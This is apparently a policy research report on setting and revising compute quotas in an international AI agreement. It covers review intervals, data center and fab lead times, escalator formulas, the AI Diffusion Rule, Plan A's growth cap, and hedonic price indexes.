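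Erben and colleagues suggest two measures against false reports of training compute that would also help here. Protected channels would let employees report what their company leaves out. Regulators would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, because its developer has either understated the compute or found a better method. This check works only on models that reviewers can test, so the parties would have to give reviewers access to unreleased models. The parties could also agree that when a concealed method is discovered, the next review will make up for the quota cut that its holder avoided.

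Random review dates would make it harder for quota holders to understate their progress when it is measured, but they would also make planning harder for honest holders. A compromise is to publish the dates on which new quotas take effect and keep the measurement dates secret. Holders could then plan for a change without knowing when their progress would be measured.

To help developers plan, Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish a non-binding projected range for future thresholds, extending far enough ahead to cover a training run, which typically takes two to six months. For a quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents that holds capability constant, the planning range of 2× to 50× implies a level between about 7,100 and 1,400 after six months, with a central value of about 3,200. That range is too wide for planning a data center, but holders would at least know that a large cut is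 likely.

The study also suggests a minimum period between adjustments, with an exception for emergencies. In a treaty with reviews every six months, a three-month minimum would stop a party from reopening the quotas after every new model release.

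## Fitting reviews to the time it takes to build data centers and fabs

A data center approved in the United States today will probably open in about two years. If the parties review quotas every six months, they will have changed its owner's quota about four times by then. They can't avoid this mismatch, but they can decide which investments a revision affects and how much warning owners get.

### How long each stage takes

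The time developers need to find a site and get permits is hard to measure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) leaves it out of its estimates because developers rarely publish it and often pursue several sites at once. Permitting can be quick, as in January 2025, when Texas took eleven days to approve the gas turbines for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene.

After approval, a large AI data center takes about 22 months to start operating in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes about another year. The US figure is the average of 18 months for sites that generate their own power and 30 for sites that wait for a grid connection.

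Individual projects vary much more. The first phase at Abilene took 13 months, while a smaller data center in Mumbai opened six years after its developer bought the land. One site in Northumberland, England, is due to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the largest US sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. xAI built its first Colossus data center, the fastest large project so far, in 122 days.

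Getting electricity is often the slowest part of building a data center. US power plants that opened in 2025 had requested their grid connection a median of five years earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). Data center companies typically ask to have power within two years, and an executive at the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of projects to miss their target dates. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that grid connections take five to ten years in many places. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also gives delivery times of two to three years for transformers and around five for gas turbines.

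Data centers get chips faster than they get power. An order for tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year to arrive, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027, which could lengthen the wait.

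Chip factories, or fabs, take longer to build than data centers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to ramp up production, its chief executive said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC chose its Arizona site in 2020, and the first fab there began commercial production in late 2024, as Focus Taiwan reported. Builders had finished the second fab by April 2026, but it won't start volume production until the second half of 2027.

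Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for equipment. A new generation of chip technology takes five to seven years from development to full production, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Owners replace chips and servers every three to six years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume four years for chips and fifteen for the building, power and cooling equipment.

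| Stage | Time | Six-month reviews in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | 2 to 6 months | At most 1 |
| Large chip order | About 6 months | 1 |
| Data center, approval to first operation | 22 to 42 months | 3 to 7 |
| Grid connection | 1 to 10 years | 2 to 20 |
| New fab, construction and ramp-up | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 10 |
| Service life of chips | 3 to 6 years | 6 to 12 |
| Service life of building, power and cooling | About 15 years | 30 |

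### A data center that opens under a smaller quota

Suppose a holder with a quota of 90,000 H100-equivalents approves a site that will house all of them and take two years to build, and the quota is meant to hold capability constant. If software efficiency triples each year, the quota will have fallen to 10,000 by the time the site opens. At the central assumption of 10× a year, it will have fallen to 900.

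How much the owner loses depends mostly on when it learns of the cut. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $4 billion to $5 billion for a 100-megawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of that. The chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so an owner that learns of the cut before ordering them risks only the building, power and cooling, which cost about $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion. If it learns afterwards, it risks the whole investment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect developers to sign longer contracts with chip designers, which would make it harder to back out in time.

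A 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so idling eight ninths of it would also cost about $175 million a month in lost income.

A quota cut may cause losses for companies other than the quota holder. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often rent data centers that others finance. A tenant with a fixed lease has to keep paying for chips it is no longer allowed to run, and if it can't, the loss passes to the owner and its lenders. Utilities also take a risk when they build power lines and plants for customers who might not use them. Osmonbekov reports that utilities now ask developers for more money to cover that risk.

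Debt and leases give an AI company's lenders and landlords a reason to oppose cuts to its compute quota. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, and the IEA expects capital spending to absorb almost all the cash that the largest ones generate in 2026. If quotas were reviewed every six months, a company that borrowed over the four-year life of its chips would face eight reviews before it repaid the loan, and thirty during a fifteen-year lease on its building.

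### Does slow construction allow longer intervals?

The same lead times are also an argument for reviewing quotas less often. A holder can't add much capacity between two reviews if a data center takes two years to build and a fab takes at least three. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6× in the year that Li measured. By the interval formula in the previous section, capacity growing at that rate doubles in 8.7 months, compared with 3.6 months for software improving 10× a year.

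Growth in capacity may also slow. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, because developers first need to buy chips, then build data centers, and eventually build fabs. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as on the earlier trend. Inspectors would probably notice a big expansion long before it opened, since Epoch AI can find large sites in satellite images by their cooling equipment.

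The argument is sound for physical capacity, with some exceptions. A holder with an empty, powered building can fill it with chips within about six months, and one that rents can get hundreds or even thousands of chips from cloud companies at a few days' notice. A capacity quota with a long review interval therefore has to count rented chips, and inspectors should keep track of empty buildings.

Quota holders can adopt better software without these delays. A better training method is code that works on chips the holder already owns, so it requires no permit, transformer or delivery. The longest wait is usually for the next training run. The IEA reports that better software and hardware together have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. In 2025, the electricity consumption of AI data centers grew only 50%.

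Slow construction could slow software progress by limiting experiments. But even if a cap halved algorithmic progress from 10× to 5× a year, as in the earlier illustration, effective compute would still grow 25-fold while a data center was being built.

Reviewers can use lead times for data centers and fabs to estimate how far a holder could exceed its quota by building. But a quota that holds capability constant has to fall as algorithms improve, even if nobody builds anything.

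### Separate quotas for owning and using compute

Because hardware changes slowly and software changes quickly, the parties could set two quotas. A capacity quota would limit the chips a party may own or rent, measured in TPP. A use quota would limit the computing it may do for training and research, measured in FLOP per month. The parties could then review the capacity quota once a year and the use quota every six months.

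In the example above, 90,000 H100s running at 40% utilization perform about 9.2 × 10^25 operations in a 30-day month. If the capacity quota stays fixed for two years while software efficiency triples annually, the parties would lower the use quota to about 1.0 × 10^25 operations a month. The owner would keep the site and all its chips, most of which would become available for other work.

If everyone complies, this doesn't reduce accuracy, because the use quota corrects for all the drift that reviewers measure. But it adds the risk of a breakout, in which a holder ignores the use quota and trains on all its chips. With nine times the permitted compute, a 90-day training run would take about 10 days if the work spread efficiently across the extra chips. After two years of 10× annual drift, the holder would have a hundred times the permitted compute, and the run would take less than a day.

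Inspectors would therefore have to monitor use almost continuously. The 90-day register updates in the MIRI draft are adequate for tracking capacity but far too slow for tracking use. If the parties can't verify use that closely, they have to rely on the capacity quota and accept deeper cuts to it.

The capacity quota would still need to fall over time to keep the potential breakout from growing. Holders could meet modest cuts by not replacing old chips. If chips last four years and a holder owns equal numbers of each age, a quarter wear out each year.

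Few holders have such an even mix, however. If a holder's purchases have grown 2.5× a year, the recent growth rate of world sales, about 62% of its computing power is less than a year old. Only 4% is due for retirement in the coming year, and another 10% the year after. Capacity cuts tied to chip age would therefore be very small for the first two years, when breakout potential would grow fastest relative to what the parties had agreed.

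### Firm schedules and notice periods

Owners need to know the quota in advance more than they need it to stay the same. The parties could give them that with a notice period, during which the old quota stays in force after a decision to change it. Or they could publish a rolling schedule, with firm levels for the next year or two and a range for later years. Each review would then fix one more period at the far end. A schedule costs less accuracy because its levels already allow for expected progress, so only the error in the forecast remains. (The escalators in the next section apply the same idea between reviews.)

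The table shows how far effective compute could exceed the intended level by the end of the period. The last column assumes that the parties scheduled cuts for progress of 10× a year, but software improved 50×.

| Period | Notice only, software 3× a year | Notice only, software 10× a year | Firm schedule, forecast too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.7× | 3.2× | 2.2× |
| 1 year | 3× | 10× | 5× |
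| 2 years | 9× | 100× | 25× |

If software improved only 2× a year, the schedule would be too strict by the same factors as in the last column.

Fixing a quota six months ahead is a good compromise when the quota has to account for improvements in software. Six months covers a typical chip order, so an owner can cancel or shrink the most expensive part of the project before committing to it. Protecting the investment in the building would require fixing the quota for the two years of construction, but the quota could then be off by up to 25×, which would defeat the purpose of most quotas.

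The published range for later years would help even less. The planning range is already too wide for data centers after six months. After two years, a quota that started at 90,000 H100-equivalents and was lowered to hold capability constant could be between 36 and 22,500 H100-equivalents. The range for the capacity quota could be much narrower, since the parties could use the use quota to correct for software progress. For example, they could fix the capacity quota for two years and promise to cut it by no more than a quarter in each of the following two.

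Training runs need less protection than buildings. The parties could give a holder up to six months to finish any run that started before a new quota took effect. A run mostly uses the methods it started with, so the extra time would add little drift. Holders would have to register each run and its planned size at the start, or they could extend an old run to escape the cut.

### Protecting existing facilities

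Governments often exempt existing facilities from new rules, and owners would surely ask for the same here. Exempting a building from all cuts for its lifetime would make the quota meaningless, since even threefold progress a year multiplies effective compute by about 14 million over fifteen years.

An exemption for chips would end sooner but would still let effective compute grow a lot. Suppose a holder may keep its existing chips until they wear out after four years but may not replace them. With an even mix of ages, a quarter of its computing power would remain after three years. Those chips would provide 6.75 times the original effective compute if software improved 3× a year, and 250 times if it improved 10×. If the holder had bought most of its chips recently, as in the example above, they would provide about 17 and 620 times the original. The exemption would also make old chips more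 valuable, so owners would try to keep them running past four years. It should therefore end on a fixed date.

The parties would also have to decide which facilities count as existing. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing, which works for tracking projects. If that were the legal test, however, a developer could cheaply clear land for a dozen data centers and claim protection for all of them. Counting only chips installed before negotiations began would be safer, though it would leave out half-built projects.

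A more limited form of protection would cover the building and its power supply but not the chips. The owner could keep its grid connection, which may have taken years to get, and use the site for other computing. This adds nothing to effective compute as long as the other equipment can't train AI models. However, the owner could refill the site with AI chips in about half a year, instead of taking two years to build a new one.

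### Paying owners for cuts

Compensation is the only remedy that doesn't directly reduce accuracy, because the quota can still fall as fast as the parties think necessary. But it can be expensive. Suppose a review idles two thirds of the chips at a 100-megawatt site that has been open for a year. If the equipment loses value evenly over four years, the idle part is still worth about $1.4 billion to $2 billion.

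The leading cloud and data center companies plan $715 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to the IEA. If all of it went to data centers, compensating owners for the same cut a year later would cost roughly $250 billion to $290 billion. States are unlikely to pay that to their rivals' companies, so each would probably have to compensate its own, which would give it another reason to vote against the cut.

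Full compensation would also encourage companies to build too much, since they would keep the profits if quotas stayed high and recover their costs if quotas fell. The parties could limit payments to the depreciated cost of chips that owners ordered before the parties announced the cut. This would cover what owners spent, but not the income or the lead over competitors they expected. Companies at the frontier would still fight the cuts, because their lead may be worth more to them than the chips.

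### Running approved models on surplus chips

The parties could let holders use surplus chips to run models that the review body has approved, so that the site keeps earning money. This fits how data centers already operate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a new site trains models at first and then moves on to running them as its chips age. A cut to the use quota would make that switch happen sooner.

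If many owners switched at once, they would earn less than planned because the extra supply would push down prices. In the Carnegie model, a 5% increase in revenue raises a data center's lifetime value by about 8.5%, so a 5% fall in prices would presumably lower it by a similar amount. Owners would still do far better than if they turned the chips off.

This remedy loses some accuracy, partly because approved models can write training data, and inspectors would have to check for that, as with the exemption for inference-only data centers discussed earlier. Approved models can also help with AI research, and they need less compute to run each year, so the same surplus chips can run more copies.

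The chips also remain available for a breakout. Removing the fast links between groups of surplus chips could slow this down. Each group could still be large enough to run an approved model, but the holder would have to reconnect the groups before using them efficiently for one big training run, and inspectors could watch for that work. The parties would have to set the group size carefully, because the largest models need many closely linked chips even to run.

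## Letting the quota change by formula between reviews

If software improves 10× a year, a fixed quota drifts 3.2× between reviews even when they are held every six months. If the agreement contains a formula for changing the quota, the parties can correct for much of this drift without meeting.

The simplest formula is an escalator, which raises or lowers the quota on a schedule fixed in advance. A relative quota follows another quantity, such as the compute of the largest known user or the world's supply of AI chips. An indexed quota follows a measured estimate of progress, much as some wages follow a consumer price index.

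### Choosing the rate of an escalator

Suppose the parties want to hold capability constant and assume that software efficiency grows by a factor *s* each year. After *t* years the quota should be

*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) / *s*^*t*

With *s* = 10, the quota falls by 17.5% a month, so a holder that starts with 10,000 H100-equivalents is allowed about 5,600 after three months and 3,200 after six. With *s* = 3, the quota falls by 8.7% a month. Monthly steps are frequent enough, because even at 10× a year a quota drifts by only about 1.2× in a month.

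If the formula assumes that software improves by a factor of *s* each year but it actually improves by a factor of *r*, effective compute after *T* years is (*r*/*s*)^*T* times the intended level. A formula that assumes 3× a year therefore leaves the quota 3.3 times too large after a year if the true rate is 10×, and a third too small if the true rate is 2×.

For the planning range of 2× to 50× a year, the best rate is 10×. It is five times the bottom of the range and a fifth of the top, so with yearly reviews the quota is never wrong by more than a factor of five in either direction. With reviews every six months, the largest error falls to a factor of 2.2. A rate of 3× would be easier to negotiate, since most published central estimates are at least that high, but it could leave the quota almost 17 times too large after a year. Parties that mainly want to stay below a ceiling should choose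 a rate above 10× and accept that the quota will probably be too strict.

An escalator also removes most of the benefit of delaying the largest training run until the last months before a review. If the escalator matches the true rate of progress, the allowance shrinks as fast as the methods improve, so there is no benefit to waiting.

Owners can't sensibly unplug 17.5% of their chips every month, so escalators suit a use quota, counted in FLOP per month, better than a capacity quota.

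### The schedule in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government nearly put an escalator into practice in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required exporters to have a license or an exemption to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It would have placed few limits on buyers in 18 allied countries, a near-total ban on buyers in China and other countries of concern, and a quota on buyers everywhere else.

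For each of the remaining countries, the quota was the 790 million TPP used in earlier examples, in total for 2025 through 2027. The bureau would normally approve licenses up to that amount and refuse them beyond it. Chips that broke, got lost or left the country no longer counted. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could have its quota raised by up to 100%. The basic quota stayed the same for all three years, so if software improved 10× a year, the effective compute it allowed would have grown a thousandfold by the end.

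Companies that met strict security requirements had a separate quota in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5,064 million at the start of 2027 (about 320,000) and then stayed the same for a year. The bureau forecast how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models, then set the quotas about 12 months behind that forecast. It published three years of quotas at once so that companies could plan.

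The schedule was a reasonable forecast of hardware growth. It raised the quota 3× in the first year and 2.7× in the second, close to the 2.6× a year by which the leading AI supercomputers had been growing. But it made no allowance for software, so a company 12 months behind in hardware would have been much less far behind in capability. Suppose frontier hardware grows 3× a year and software improves 10×, and everyone uses the same methods. Effective compute at the frontier then grows 30× a year, and a company with a third of the frontier's hardware is only about four months behind in capability.

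The schedule also rose by equal amounts each quarter within a year, so the percentage increase fell from 50% in the first quarter to 20% in the fourth. Because progress in chips and software compounds, an escalator should rise by equal percentages instead.

The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule in May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying. The rule is therefore useful as a detailed design example, but it provides no evidence of how quota holders behave under such a rule.

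### Quotas that follow someone else's compute

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained relative limits. A company from the United States or an allied country could apply for a general authorization to build data centers abroad. An authorized company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

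The amount of compute these percentages allow grows with the company's holdings. A company that owned a million H100-equivalents could place 70,000 of them (about 1.1 billion TPP) in a single non-allied country, which is more than the country's whole three-year quota under ordinary licenses. If its holdings then grew 2.5× in a year, it could place 175,000 there.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security also limited chip exports to China and Macau relative to US sales. For each chip model, the total TPP exported there may be no more than half the total that US customers have received for use in the United States. The count runs from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the license application. If US customers had received a million chips with the TPP of an H100, exporters could send half a million to China, totaling 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times the country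 quota in the AI Diffusion Rule.

The limit depends on cumulative sales, so it can rise but never fall. The rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when the bureau published it and that fall below fixed ceilings on speed and memory bandwidth. Sales of newer models don't add to the total, so the limit should eventually level off as US customers switch to them.

The 50% limit is also a poor measure of the balance of computing power between the two countries, because it doesn't depend on the faster chips that US customers buy but exporters can't send to China, or on the chips China makes itself.

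### Limits relative to the largest training run

A relative limit is most useful for keeping a regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that developers will release 6 to 35 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with a median of 14 to 16. For fixed thresholds, they expect 103 to 306 models to have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 to have passed 10^26.

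The range of 6 to 35 is a yearly count, whereas 103 to 306 is a running total, so comparing them directly overstates the gap. Even so, more models pass a fixed threshold each year, while the number near the largest run hardly changes.

That stability comes from how developers divide their compute. In 2023, about 90% of the training compute in Kumar and Manning's data went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Suppose the largest run uses 30% of a year's training compute, and the other runs within a factor of ten use 60%. If those other runs average a third of the largest run's size, they use an average of 10% of the total each, so there are six. Doubling everyone's compute doubles the size of every run, but there are still six other runs within a factor of ten of the largest.

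The forecast relies on a database of notable models and on trends from 2017 to 2023, so it probably misses many smaller models. The highest projection by Erben and colleagues, 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP by August 2026, shows how widely such counts can differ. But the case for a relative threshold doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Because the threshold rises as fast as the largest run, the capability it allows can keep rising even while the count of models stays steady. A quota defined as a share of world supply has the same weakness. If world capacity kept growing at the 2.6× a year that Li measured while software improved 10× a year, the effective compute of a holder with a constant 10% share would grow 26-fold a year, compared with tenfold under a fixed quota.

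### Plan A's cap on growth

Under Plan A, countries would cap the growth of their compute production at fourfold a year and sell tradable permits for it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares the permits with a tax on capital and points out that selling permits makes the limit easier to enforce than a tax on finished data centers, because companies have to pay before they build. It adds that closely monitoring the zones where companies may build would make evasion harder still. The permits affect only who gets to build, not how fast the total grows.

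The plan relies on slowing software progress to keep that growth safe. If the slowdown worked completely, effective compute would grow about as fast as the stock of chips. If software kept improving 10× a year while that stock grew fourfold, effective compute would grow 40-fold.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the chips stockpiled under Plan A would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033, and a day or less after one in 2040.

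Davidson's totals imply that compute grows about 4.6× a year until 2033 and 1.9× a year after that. The slower rate may be why Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, describe the cap as one doubling a year.

The plan's main safeguard against the deal collapsing is mutually assured compute destruction, meaning that the United States and China could each destroy the other's chips if it did. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists this among the ideas that people will discuss most. Another possible reply to Davidson is that the danger depends on both the speed of the explosion and how well people can control AI when it starts, and the deal would give people time to learn how to control it.

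It is doubtful that the threat of destruction would work. In the discussion of the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author compares the threat with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Nothing gives an equally clear warning that AI is about to become dangerous, so each side would have to act on the judgment of experts who disagree.

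The essay also objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what countries may do with their compute. In the scenario, the US and Chinese presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by threatening and yelling at each other. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that the plan would improve on the status quo even without one.

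A growth formula reduces the problem, because the parties no longer have to argue every year about how much compute to add. But the objection still applies in full to any change in the formula. If new evidence suggests that fourfold growth is too fast, someone needs the authority to lower it.

### Following a measured index

An index avoids the need to forecast progress years ahead. Carbon markets already use a version of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes two ways in which governments hand out free emission allowances. Under grandfathering, a company receives a fixed fraction of its past emissions, and governments lower the fraction over time, which makes it an escalator. Under benchmarking,

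allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

For a steelmaker, output is the tons of steel it produces, and the benchmark is the emissions per ton at an efficient plant. The assistance factor is 1 unless the government wants to help or penalize a company. If a company makes a million tons and the benchmark is 1.5 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, it gets 1.5 million allowances. If the best plants improve and the benchmark falls to 1.2, the company gets 1.2 million for the same output.

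A similar formula for AI could lower a holder's compute allowance as the best developers need less compute for the same result. But the carbon formula doesn't limit output. If the compute needed per task fell to a tenth and a holder ran ten times as many tasks, its allowance would stay the same. The parties would have to hold the output term fixed to keep capability constant.

The AI Diffusion Rule came close to indexing a threshold in this way. It restricted exports of model weights (a model's learned parameters) for unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted any model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best openly published model on a set of common benchmarks. As open models improved, the effective threshold could rise above 10^26 but never fall below it. This made sense for an export rule, because there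 is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. A quota meant to hold capability constant needs to fall as algorithms improve.

### How far each design can drift

The table shows the largest change in a quota's effective compute before the parties next reset it. A value of 1 means no change, and values below 1 mean the quota has become stricter. All the quotas are measured in TPP or FLOP, so faster chips add little.

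| Design | Software 2× a year | Software 3× a year | Software 10× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed for three years | 8 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Fixed, with yearly review | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Continuous 3× correction, with yearly review | 0.67 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Continuous 10× correction, with yearly review | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Continuous 3× correction, no review for three years | 0.30 | 1 | 37 |
| Company schedule in the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 to 2027 | 64 | 216 | 8,000 |
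| Constant share of world capacity growing 2.6× a year, for three years | 141 | 475 | 17,600 |
| Fourfold growth a year, as in Plan A, for three years | 512 | 1,728 | 64,000 |

Some of the growth in the last three rows is intentional. Plan A calls for compute to grow 64-fold in three years, and if it also stopped software progress, effective compute would grow by only that much.

For parties that want to hold capability constant, even a cautious correction is much better than none. If software improves 10× a year and the formula corrects for only 3×, the quota is 3.3 times too large at a yearly review, instead of 10 times. The parties still need reviews because the error compounds. Without them, the quota would be 11 times too large after two years and 37 times after three.

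Relative quotas belong in agreements meant to preserve each party's share of total compute. They can't keep that total at a safe level, so parties that care about both need a separate limit on it.

### Manipulating the figures

Quota holders have nothing to manipulate between reviews if the escalator depends only on the calendar. Every other formula relies on reported data, often from people with an interest in the result.

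Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter supplies the figures for its own sales in the United States and China. Every two chips it wrongly reports as sold for use in the United States would let it ship one more to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security plans to check the figures routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It can probably catch invented sales by asking the customers, but chips that a real customer buys and then quietly moves abroad are harder to detect.

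Hidden chips distort a quota set as a share of world supply. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and one state is entitled to 20% of it. If the state hides 10 units, inspectors count only 90 and allow it 18, so it can have up to 28 including the hidden units. The undercount also shrinks every other holder's quota by a tenth.

Companies could game benchmarks in a different way. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company could have published an open model tuned to score well on them, which would have freed its own unpublished models from export limits up to the same score. If a quota falls as measured progress rises, its holders would instead want progress to look slower, and could achieve this by keeping their best methods secret.

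An index calculated in good faith can also change suddenly. If a review body had relied on the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4, a formula without safeguards would have cut everyone's quota by 80% in about a month.

### Floors, ceilings and an end date

Limiting how fast the quota can change prevents most of the damage from a single bad measurement. The limits can come from the planning range, where progress of 2× a year corresponds to a cut of 5.6% a month and progress of 50× to a cut of 28%. An index could move the monthly cut between those limits, and a reading that implied a cut outside them would have to wait for the next review.

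The quota also needs a floor, because inspectors can't enforce a quota that is too small. MIRI estimates that finding a hidden site is already uncertain at 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the formula cuts the quota 10× a year, a quota of 10,000 reaches that level after one year and a quota of 100,000 after two. When they sign, the parties should know the date the quota will reach its floor. After that date, the quota can no longer hold capability constant, and they will need other measures, such as limits on algorithmic research. The AI Diffusion Rule set a different kind of floor by letting any eligible buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

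Quotas set as a share of world supply need a ceiling. The parties could allow each holder its share or a fixed amount of total processing performance (TPP), whichever is lower. Exempt categories of chips also need a ceiling. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if consumer chip production were on track to roughly double, Plan A would introduce tradable permits for those chips, redesign them so that they can't train AI, or both.

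Finally, the formula should expire unless a review renews it. The AI Diffusion Rule set levels only through 2027 and left later years to annual reviews by four government departments. A treaty has no single government to make that decision, so the parties also need to agree on what happens if a review fails.

Freezing the quota at its last level would reward holders for blocking the review, since every month of delay gives them more effective compute. Cutting everyone to the floor would put pressure on all holders, but on some more than others. The critical essay on Plan A raises this problem about destroying chips, because a country whose economy depends less on AI could gain from a loss that both sides share.

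If a review is missed, the safest default is to let the correction continue at 10× a year until the next one is due, because neither side then knows in advance that it will gain from blocking the talks. With reviews every six months, the formula would expire a year after the last successful review, when the quota could already be five times too large or too small.

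## How price statistics separate quality from quantity

Before parties can tie a quota to an index of progress, they need a measure of how much the technology has improved. Statistical agencies have the same problem with computer prices, because new computers often cost the same as last year's models but do more.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) compares two desktop computers that each sold for $1,200. The 2004 model had 1 gigabyte of memory and a 60-gigabyte hard drive, while the 2010 model had 8 gigabytes and a 700-gigabyte drive. An index that recorded no price change would miss a large fall in the price of computing.

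The error would also distort estimates of how much an economy produces, because agencies calculate output by dividing spending by a price index. *Performance Measures for Computers* gives a hypothetical example. In 1953 manufacturers sell three UNIVACs, an early commercial computer, at $400,000 each. In 1955 they sell ten newer machines at $600,000 each, so spending rises fivefold. If a new machine is worth 1.5 UNIVACs, the higher price reflects only better quality, and output has also risen fivefold. If it is worth 1.8 UNIVACs, the quality-adjusted price has fallen 17% and output has risen sixfold.

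### Following the same model

The simplest solution is to compare only identical products. A matched-model index follows the price of each model from one period to the next and averages the changes. Since the models stay the same, none of the price change can come from better quality.

If a manufacturer changes a product, the agency can ask how much the change cost. In one of the bureau's examples, the price of a nail rises from $1.25 to $2.00 when its maker starts galvanizing it, which costs 50 cents. The agency subtracts the 50 cents and records a price increase of 20% instead of 60%. Computer makers can rarely provide this figure because so many components change at once.

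A matched-model index works well as long as sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive. If sellers instead keep each model at one price until they withdraw it, the whole price change happens when a new model replaces an old one, and the index leaves out that change.

Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, show that Intel now prices its chips this way. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2017, Intel dropped 13 processors and introduced 12, but kept the prices of the other 79 unchanged. Earlier that year, it had replaced a $182 processor with one that ran 11% faster at the same price. A strict matched-model index would record no price change in either case.

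### Hedonic regression step by step

Hedonic regression compares different models by estimating how much buyers pay for each characteristic. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Collect the prices and characteristics of many models in two periods.
2. Fit the equation ln(price) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(speed) + *b*₂ ln(memory) + *dD* + error, where *D* is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second.
3. Calculate *e*^*d* − 1, which is the price change between the periods with speed and memory held constant.

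The coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂ show how price varies with each characteristic. If *b*₁ is 0.5, a computer that is twice as fast costs 2^0.5 times as much, or about 41% more.

Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Last year's computer | This year's computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Speed | 2 GHz | 4 GHz |
| Memory | 8 GB | 16 GB |

Suppose that a regression on several hundred models gives *b*₁ = 0.5 and *b*₂ = 0.2. At last year's prices, the new computer would have cost

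$1,000 × 2^0.5 × 2^0.2 ≈ $1,625.

It actually costs $1,000, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen 38%. If all the other models fit the same pattern, *d* is ln(1,000 / 1,625), or about −0.485, and *e*^−0.485 − 1 is again −38%. The regression needs more than these two computers to separate the effects of speed, memory and time.

The new computer has twice the speed and twice the memory of the old one but counts as only about 1.6 old ones, because hedonic regression values an improvement by what buyers pay for it. The percentage increase in value may be larger or smaller than the technical gain.

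An agency can also use the coefficients to adjust the price of a single product. In the bureau's model of 2,022 desktop computers, an extra gigabyte of memory was worth $25.77. If a manufacturer adds 1.5 gigabytes to a $1,000 computer without raising the price, the agency subtracts $38.66 from the new price and records a 3.9% price drop.

### From IBM's computers to Intel's chips

Until December 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures US economic output, held its computer price index at 100, as if computer prices never changed. It then introduced hedonic indexes for computers and peripherals that it had developed with IBM. Three outside studies of mainframes, covering various periods between 1951 and 1984, supported the change, finding that quality-adjusted prices fell 21 to 27% a year.

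Consumer prices proved harder to adjust. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment* explains that the consumer price index used hedonic regressions for PCs from January 1998 to September 2003. The bureau then switched to looking up the prices of individual components online because PC configurations changed quickly. It never applied the regression's adjustments for chip speed, which staff considered unreliable. In 2018 the consumer index adopted hedonic regression for smartphones.

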